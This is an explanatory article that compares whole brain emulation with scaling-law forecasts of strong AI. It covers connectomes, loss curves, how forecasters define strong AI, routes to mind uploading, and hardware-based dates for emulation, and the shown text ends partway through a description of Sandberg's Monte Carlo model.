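# Brain emulation and forecasts that scaling will produce strong AI

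## What is a brain emulation, and what does a scaling forecast assume?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a machine mind by copying a brain. Researchers would map a brain in fine physical detail, work out how its parts behave, and run the result as a program. If the copy were good enough, it would do what the original brain does, and for the same reasons. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. The most advanced attempts have been with worms, fish larvae and flies.

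Most people who now try to predict when machines will match human minds extend the trend toward larger AI models, rather than considering brain emulation. Strong AI means a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, however it was built. A scaling forecast derives the date of strong AI from growth in the computing power, data and size of trained models. Emulation and scaling both take a great deal of computing, but most of what an emulation needs has no counterpart in a scaling forecast.

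### Copying a brain and imitating one

A brain works mainly through its neurons, cells that send electrical pulses down long, thin branches. Neurons connect at synapses, junctions that pass the signal from one cell to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Each neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses and fires its own pulse when the total passes a threshold. Even one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex holds roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025).

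A connectome is a static map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that join them. It does not show neural dynamics, meaning how the activity of neurons changes from moment to moment. It records only one instant of plasticity, the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns and remembers. It also contains little about neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond.

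Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished emulation from simulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causal workings behind those outputs, at a chosen level of detail.

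Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could learn to imitate the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions, perhaps very convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either recall the memory or find that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the diarist's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

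An emulation copies a brain only at a chosen level of detail. The modeller has to decide whether to stop at whole neurons, parts of neurons or single molecules, and nobody yet knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation and treat its accuracy as something to measure separately afterwards, so the label does not guarantee quality. A system with nothing like a brain inside it could still be strong AI, and could outperform any emulation.

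### What an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and running the model in a real or virtual body. To compare emulation with AI forecasts, it helps to separate the rules a model follows from the machine it runs on. Under that separation, an emulation needs a scan, recordings of activity, rules for turning the scan into a running model, and computing power.

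The scan comes from a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

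Recordings have to come from a living brain, so researchers who want a recording and a scan of the same animal must make the recording first. A connectome can show that one neuron connects to another without showing how readily the receiving neuron fires, so modellers use recordings to adjust such quantities until the model's activity resembles the recorded activity. They also hold back some recordings to test the model, since a failure to predict them means the model is wrong somewhere. As of the 2025 survey, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell.

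The rules in a brain emulation are equations for neurons and synapses. The simplest treat a neuron as a point that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. The more complex Hodgkin-Huxley equations model the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. A synapse's strength can be fixed or change with use. Modelers have to choose among these options and then find values for the equations' parameters. No one yet knows how to work out those values from the brain's structure alone.

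Computers by themselves can meet only one of the four requirements, computing power. Software helps with the other three by tracing neurons in images and fitting equations to recordings, but laboratories have to produce those images and recordings first. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Within hardware, they consider memory and the links between chips the main bottleneck for emulating mammalian brains, and raw processing power a lesser concern. An estimate of when the hardware will be affordable therefore does not predict when the other three requirements will be met.

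### What a scaling law says

Training a language model starts with pretraining. A company feeds a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) an enormous quantity of text, and adjusts the values so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures the network's prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A log-perplexity of 0.9 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent, as a geometric average.

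Scaling laws relate this loss to the resources that go into training. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, reported that loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of design such as the network's width or depth made very little difference within a wide range. For computation, the simplest form of the law is:

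L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computation spent on training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Under a power law, multiplying C by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about 11 percent. The sixth tenfold increase would require a hundred thousand times as much computation as the first, but would reduce the loss by only a little over half as much in absolute terms.

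Companies care about this because small experiments let them predict how a large, expensive run will turn out. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and is rewarded for success. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining, and regards the techniques that companies add later as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

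### From a law to a date

A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of computation, but not the date when that computation will be available. To get a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast training runs are growing and how large a run strong AI would take. If the required run is R times the size of today's largest, and the largest run grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is log R / log g. As a hypothetical example, if strong AI needs a run 1,000 times larger than today's largest and runs grow fourfold a year, the wait is about five years.

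The growth rate can be estimated from records of chips and spending. The required size is much harder to estimate, because no scaling law gives the loss at which a model becomes able to do nearly all intellectual work. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

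The five-year example rests on what might be called the strict scaling assumption, that more computation, more data and a bigger network will produce strong AI without changes to the algorithms or training methods. The loose scaling assumption is that strong AI will come from this growth together with better algorithms and training methods.

Forecasters can put the loose assumption into the same formula by treating better methods as extra computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines "effective compute" as training computation times the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up figures to show how a company might measure such a multiplier. The company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and works out that its 2025 methods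 would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, so the new methods have a multiplier of about three. If training computation grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the five-year wait shrinks to less than three years.

However, the effects of size and method are not fully separable. Davidson notes that some improvements save much computation only in large runs. In another invented example, a new network design saves about a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP and three quarters of it at 10²⁵. The credit the design deserves therefore depends on how large the runs have become.

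The loose assumption can also produce very early dates. Cotra starts from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, probably in large part because AI was doing more of the research. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on AI systems finding better ways to train AI systems, and very little on larger training runs.

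### Why size alone does not describe recent progress

Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

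Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If computation grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. Under the simple power law above, a company that had been doubling its training computation every year would have had to start multiplying it by more than 130 every year to bend the line that far through size alone.

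gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up quickly with computing power it already had. That would explain part of the bend, because it would make the early line too flat and the later one too steep. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. These are fair reasons not to read "seven times" as a new permanent rate. They are weaker support for the strict assumption, since gw's account includes two years of ordinary research progress arriving at once, and such progress comes from changes in method.

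The flat stretch before the bend is at least as strong evidence against size alone as the bend itself. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar pretraining losses, yet the later model is far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

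Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show something similar. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated that such models, compared at equal pretraining loss, still improve about half as fast as the best of them do overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

Better methods also improve pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of what a leading model takes, so the exact ratios may not hold at full size. The data improved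 through better collection and filtering as well as greater quantity, so a forecast that counted only quantity would have missed the gains from collection and filtering.

So the strict assumption doesn't describe how AI has been improving, and any scaling forecast worth taking seriously rests on the loose one. The loose assumption allows for any way of training a model better, including cleaner data, new network designs, reinforcement learning, and even discoveries that AI systems make about training their successors. Slicing a brain, tracing its neurons and fitting equations to its activity is a different kind of work, and its progress depends on microscopes and living tissue as well as on chips. This raises the question of whether a scaling forecast covers the possibility that strong AI could come from copying a brain.

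## Which forms of mind uploading do scaling forecasts leave out?

A forecast of strong AI can leave out brain emulation in three ways. The forecaster may define strong AI in a way that excludes emulations, however well they work. The definition may include emulations, but the model used to predict the date may omit what they require, such as microscopes and brain tissue. Or the forecaster may have considered emulation and judged it too unlikely to affect the date.

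A forecast that excludes emulations by definition covers a narrower question, but this doesn't make it less accurate. If emulation is missing from the forecast's model, the predicted date can be too late, because the model omits one route to the outcome. If a forecast leaves emulation out because its probability seems negligible, that is partly a judgement about neuroscience, so progress in neuroscience could overturn it.

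### What forecasters count as success

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular AI forecasts, defines its milestones by ability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines one of them, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), as an AI that equals or beats the best human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition applies regardless of how the AI was built.

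A footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) states this as a test. If the system were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it must be able to fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. It does not have to do them all at once, but must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

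An emulation of one lawyer would not meet the definition, since she could not also do the work of accountants, engineers and translators. A collection of several thousand emulated experts might meet it. They would have to run cheaply, because a tenth of American remote jobs means millions of workers at once. The only other objection would be that the collection isn't an "AI system", and the definition doesn't settle that. Some people would call it an AI system, and others would call it a workforce of people who live in computers.

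*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts put a similar question to 2,778 AI researchers. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An emulation could work as an unaided machine, but a faithful copy of the world's best surgeon would only equal her unless it ran faster or somebody improved it. An emulation that cost more to run than a human worker's salary would also fail to meet the definition, although it would still be strong AI. An older forecast from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on AI forecasting, used a definition that suits emulations better, which was AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks "as well as a human professional".

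The AI Futures Project points out that the survey respondents' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the respondents can't have been applying the definitions literally. We can therefore infer little about what they had in mind from whether the wording technically includes emulations.

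Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single software system must survive a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car using a robot, solve interview-style programming problems, and average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. An emulated person is software and should pass the Turing test easily, but even a perfect emulation of almost anyone would score below 90 percent on MMLU. The exam's designers estimated that experts would average about 90 percent if each answered only the questions in their own field, and the ordinary people they tested averaged 34.5 percent.

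Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, instead defined the outcome by how people would reach it. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), he used "prosaic" AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that people build without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He had in mind large neural networks and reinforcement learning, so emulations fall outside the category he was describing, and his definition comes closest of those here to excluding them outright. An emulation could still fit his wording, since the attraction of copying a brain is that nobody has to understand intelligence first.

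### What sets the date

A brain emulation may meet a forecaster's definition of strong AI even if the forecaster's model includes no way for one to be developed. The AI Futures Project is the clearest example because it publishes its calculations.

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project begins with an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute such an AI would take. They do this by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, or "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. They give most weight to uplift. The simplest version of that method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that the wait is:

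T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give, and d is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The fuller model then tracks the AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions and experiments, until AI research no longer needs people. To reach TED-AI, it converts skill at AI research into general ability, a step the forecasters admit is very rough. The model has no input for the price of an electron microscope or the number of neurons recorded, so its forecast date wouldn't change if a laboratory finished a human connectome tomorrow. It therefore can't forecast TED-AI arriving as a group of emulated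 experts, even though the definition could include one.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecast from a research institute that tracks AI trends, goes further. It projects the computation available each year from investment and hardware prices, then adjusts for better algorithms. Epoch AI counts transformative AI as achieved once the result exceeds an estimated requirement. Because this outcome is defined as an amount of computation, an emulation could change the whole economy and the model would still not count transformative AI as achieved until a large enough training run was possible.

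Open Philanthropy asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. That question suits trained models, which have improved at some tasks well before others. Emulation would probably not pass through a 20 percent stage in the same way. An early emulation might be too damaged to work at all, but one that worked properly could do nearly everything the original person could.

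Forecasts based on a biological figure, such as the amount of computation a brain performs, also leave out brain emulation, because they use the figure to estimate how large a trained system must be. A survey has no single model that can be checked for this omission. Some of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey may have allowed for emulation, but readers can't tell how many from the medians.

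### How seriously forecasters take emulation

None of these forecasts gives a separate probability that emulation will arrive first. In the *AI Futures Model*, uploading appears in a footnote about what happens after AI has automated research. Kokotajlo wants to check his estimates of how fast AI could then improve against "soft upper bounds such as 'just do human uploads'". He seems to mean that advanced AI could always fall back on copying human minds, which limits how hard further progress can be. Uploading here comes after strong AI and depends on it. The footnote is evidence that uploading was not simply forgotten when it was left out of the main model, but it gives no estimate.

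In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), Müller and Bostrom gave AI researchers a list of approaches and asked which might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose as many as they liked. Of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation. The survey also went to the hundred most cited AI researchers, and none of those who replied chose emulation, even though it was on the list. However, only 29 of them replied, and they did so more than a decade ago, when few people expected language models to get very far either.

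The mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project is also limited because its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. This excludes one of the easier ways to imagine emulation arriving first, which is a long restriction on large training runs that doesn't apply to brain research. The assumption is reasonable for estimating how soon AI could arrive, but the resulting dates don't show what emulation's chances would be in a world that restrained AI.

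### What sceptics of scaling expect instead

Doubts about scaling might seem to help the case for emulation, since some other route would have to produce strong AI if scaling failed. The best-known evidence of such doubts is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said much the same about language models a month earlier.

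The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers. According to AAAI (2025), it had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, and 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation. Only 19 percent worked mainly in corporate research, which produces the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a body. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the headline result comes from roughly 150 to 260 people with a particular interest in the subject.

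The majority doubted something close to the strict scaling assumption, that size alone will be enough. They had a point in that respect, because recent progress has depended heavily on new methods, as OpenAI's loss figures show. But they answered before spring 2025, and much of the gain from reasoning models came later. Respondents might see those models as a new approach or as scaled-up reinforcement learning, and neither view implies that strong AI is far away.

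Other answers in the AAAI survey suggest what respondents thought was missing from scaling. About 62 percent of those who answered on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and logical statements. Three-quarters of those who answered on embodied AI thought that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Both are ways of designing an AI rather than copying a brain. A forecaster who takes the survey seriously should move some probability away from pure scaling, mostly to approaches like these.

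### Uploads that copy the brain's parts

Mind uploading is any process meant to move or copy a person's mind to a computer, and the methods have quite different requirements. Neuron-by-neuron emulation, which starts from a brain scan and recordings of living tissue, is the clearest example of a form that scaling forecasts leave out.

Machine learning already plays a large part in this work, so the use of trained networks doesn't distinguish emulation from scaling. The Foresight Institute's report *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes several proposals that depend on it. David Dalrymple of Oxford suggested slicing and imaging a brain, then using AI to fill in the parameters missing from the images. He would check the results against human brain slices and organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from human cells. A larger and better network might well fill in those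 parameters more accurately, but it would still need the images, which no amount of text could replace.

Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed simulating the brain's development instead. His model begins with a single precursor cell and simulates how it produces neural tissue. Researchers could grow a standard "blueprint" brain, then adjust it to resemble a particular person using data such as EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp. This would avoid slicing anybody's brain, but it would capture far less of the person because EEG cannot distinguish individual neurons, let alone synapses. A working blueprint brain would be enough for strong AI, even without the personal adjustment. This approach also falls outside scaling, since the model's rules come from biology.

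Gradual replacement would upload a living brain one neuron at a time. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, describes a version in *The Singularity* (2010). A tiny device attaches to one neuron and records the signals that go in and out. When it can predict what the neuron will do, it takes over the neuron's job, perhaps sending the calculations by radio to a computer outside the skull. Other devices replace the remaining neurons one by one, and the patient might be awake throughout, until the computer is doing all the work.

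In principle, this avoids a major difficulty of emulation, which is working out from dead tissue how a neuron behaved when it was alive, because each device learns from its own living neuron. But surgeons would have to place tens of billions of devices without harming the brain, and the devices would have to reproduce the way neurons change as a person learns. Existing technology is far from able to do this. At the Oxfordshire workshop, Sumner Norman of Caltech said that electrodes would have to improve a great deal to cover even a significant part of the human cortex.

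The closest existing devices assist neurons without replacing them. Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They trained a model on each patient's recordings to predict the activity that normally accompanies successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with the predicted pattern. Scores on memory tests rose by roughly a third, an impressive result for a memory aid.

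Gradually replacing a brain with artificial parts depends on surgery and implants, so no scaling forecast covers it. It also fits poorly with definitions of strong AI that refer to "unaided machines", because a person with a half-artificial brain is neither an unaided machine nor an ordinary human worker. The process would produce strong AI in the forecasters' sense only at the end, when the artificial brain, or a copy of it, could run without the body.

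### Models trained on brain recordings

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce a brain's activity without mapping its wiring. Wang, Fahey, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this for part of the mouse brain in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published in *Nature*. They showed film clips to eight mice and recorded more than 900 minutes of activity in the visual cortex. Then they trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response from the video, with separate components for the animal's eye movements and behaviour.

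The network predicted responses to new clips and to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving noise patterns. When the team kept the network's shared core and fitted the remaining parts to a short recording from a new mouse, the resulting network made better predictions than one trained on that mouse alone. The network also helped to predict the anatomical types of neurons and which of them connected to each other, although it was trained only on activity.

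The team applied scaling on a small scale. They pooled data from many animals and trained one large network that transferred to new cases, much as companies do when they train language models on text. Under the definitions used by Zanichelli and colleagues, the network is a simulation because it matches the neurons' outputs without copying the circuit that produces them. It also models only vision, so it can't reproduce how an animal finds food or remembers a maze.

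The data are the only part of this method that scaling forecasts don't count. Unlike text, which accumulates on the internet, neural recordings require living animals and microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective bandwidth of these recordings, meaning the number of neurons multiplied by the sampling rate, rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, which works out at roughly 31 percent a year. The largest recordings in mice now cover about a million neurons, around 1 percent of the brain. The growth in bandwidth would limit the progress of a company that tried to reach strong AI this way, however many chips it bought.

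A group at the Oxfordshire workshop proposed "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". They would record a mouse for its whole life, then train a network to reproduce its behaviour from the video and sound, without first needing to understand how the brain works. Afterwards, they would scan the mouse's connectome to check that the network was equivalent to the animal. They would also compare how the model of a two-year-old mouse and the real mouse reacted to unfamiliar tasks. The estimated cost was about $10 million. The Foresight Institute lists the project sixth of eight by participants' votes. Only the top three received grants, the largest of them $3,000, and the project remained a proposal with no results.

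### Models trained on one person's records

A person's writings are far easier to collect than their neural activity. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then they asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answers.

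Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80 percent. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of GPT-3's answers more often than Dennett's. Participants without a background in philosophy did little better than chance. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so a newer model would probably fool more of the experts. That would show that it wrote like Dennett on subjects about which he published an unusually large amount.

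Larger studies usually put information about a person in a general model's instructions instead of training the model further. Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model was then asked to answer a long social survey as each person would. It matched people's answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later.

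That figure has encouraged talk of digital twins, but later results are less promising. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built twins of people from extensive questionnaires, then ran 19 new studies comparing people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture how people differ from each other, but did not much improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The two results use different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. The later one is the better guide to whether a model has captured an individual, because the studies tested a lot of behaviour that the twins' source material had not covered.

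### The diary as a test

The diary example from Zanichelli and colleagues suggests a way to decide whether any of these trained models amounts to an upload. An interviewer could ask the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions and see whether it makes one up.

A diary contains little information compared with a brain. At a generous ten bits per word, a million-word diary holds roughly ten million bits. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has 523 million synapses, so the diary holds less than one bit for every fifty of them. The diarist's brain is more than a million times larger than that cubic millimetre.

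The diary method may need much less information about a person than a description of every synapse. The language model has already learned from the writing of millions of people what most people are like and how most childhoods go, so the diary has to supply only what makes this person different. This works for opinions and style, which people largely share with others who resemble them, but not for memories the diary doesn't mention. The model can use what it learned about other childhoods to invent a plausible memory, which makes the fabrication harder to detect.

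The Lo-Fi mouse would do better on the original question, since the cameras would have been running throughout its infancy. But the recording would also include events that the mouse had forgotten, and the network might "remember" them anyway. Researchers would also have to test whether the network lacked the memories the mouse had lost, to tell whether it had copied the mouse's memory or only the film. Recordings of neurons measure the brain more directly, but different circuits can produce the same recorded activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters uniquely.

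Zanichelli and colleagues also rate models on several scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the treatment of time. A language model trained on a diary is at the bottom of these three scales, even if it passes the memory test by luck. Its connections do not come from any brain, its artificial neurons are all of one kind, and it represents before and after crudely, if at all.

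A model trained on a person's diary can still count as an attempt at uploading in the loose sense of a process meant to copy somebody's mind, and a grieving family might call it one. None of the trained models so far is an emulation. But calling such a model an upload doesn't change when a scaling forecast expects strong AI. To imitate a mathematician well enough to prove her next theorem, a model would need the mathematical ability to prove it. Her diary might supply her tone and opinions, but that ability would have to come from the general model underneath, and scaling forecasts already try to predict when that model will arrive.

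## How is a date for brain emulation worked out from computer hardware?

A hardware-based forecast dates a technology to the year when enough computing power becomes affordable. For brain emulation, a forecaster decides how much biological detail the model will contain, works out how many operations per second it would need, and finds the year when a research project could pay for a computer that fast.

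A scaling forecast also compares a requirement with a trend, but it counts the total FLOP used to train a model. A hardware-based forecast of emulation counts FLOP/s, the number of operations the computer does each second while running the emulated brain. It usually leaves out the computing needed beforehand to fit the brain model to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues found too variable to estimate.

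### The 2008 roadmap

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail for brain emulation. A level 4 model tracks the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses. A level 5 model divides each neuron into compartments and tracks the voltages and ion channels in each. More detailed levels include the chemicals inside the cell, then its proteins, then single molecules and quantum effects.

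To some extent, computing power can replace understanding. Modelling a brain's molecules takes mostly basic physics and an enormous computer, while modelling whole brain regions could be done on a small computer but would require knowing what each region does.

For each level, the computing requirement is:

C = N × f × s

Here N is the number of things the model tracks, f is the FLOP needed to update one of them, and s is the number of updates per second. At level 5, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 FLOP for each and 10,000 updates per second, which comes to 10²² FLOP/s. The year when a project can afford this is:

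t = t₀ + D × log₁₀(C / (B × p))

B is the budget in dollars, p is the FLOP/s that a dollar bought in the starting year t₀, and D is the number of years computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a dollar spent on ordinary computers in 2007 bought 2.33 million FLOP/s, growing tenfold about every 6.4 years. At that rate, a project with $1 million would have to wait nearly 36 years for the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that level 4 needs. For supercomputers, they used a tenfold increase every 3.7 years.

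| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year, ordinary computers | Earliest year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in parts of neurons | 10²² | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2087 | 2044 |
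| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2201 | 2111 |

The roadmap gives no dates for levels 1, 2 and 11. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most experts thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected that the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. Even if the majority were right, the table's dates would still range from 2019 to 2087.

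The years look more exact than they are. Multiplying the roadmap's own inputs for level 4 (10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP each, 1,000 updates a second) gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. The supercomputer dates have a larger problem. They are supposed to assume a budget of $1 million, but they match a calculation that starts from Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost roughly $100 million. A real $1 million budget would push them all back by about seven years. Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs "quite debatable" and pointed out that a factor of ten moves a date by only about five years, so neither error invalidates the exercise.

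The choice of price trend has mattered more. The American supercomputer El Capitan can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million, so a dollar buys about 3 billion FLOP/s. For 2024, the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers predicted about 1 billion, and its trend for supercomputers predicted more than 200 billion. Chips made for AI provide more FLOP/s per dollar because their arithmetic is less precise, though it may be precise enough for modelling neurons. Still, the table's slower column looks like the better guide.

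### Earlier estimates

The roadmap also lists older estimates of the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He worked out how many instructions a computer needs to process an image about as well as the retina does, then scaled the number up to the size of the brain and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. A much higher estimate, 10²⁸, assumes that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape.

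A single graphics chip can now exceed 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure for a whole human brain. But Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the brain's job by any means, as Joseph Carlsmith later did for forecasts of AI. An image-processing program can do the retina's work without modelling any retinal cells. An emulation has to model the cells, so Moravec's figure is at best a lower limit for emulation.

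### Sandberg's model

The roadmap's dates are only for hardware. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) adds scanning and neuroscience, and replaces the fixed inputs with random ones. Its Monte Carlo method draws a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this 100,000 times to show how the results are spread.

Each run first draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level. This level determines the FLOP/s required. The run then draws a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.

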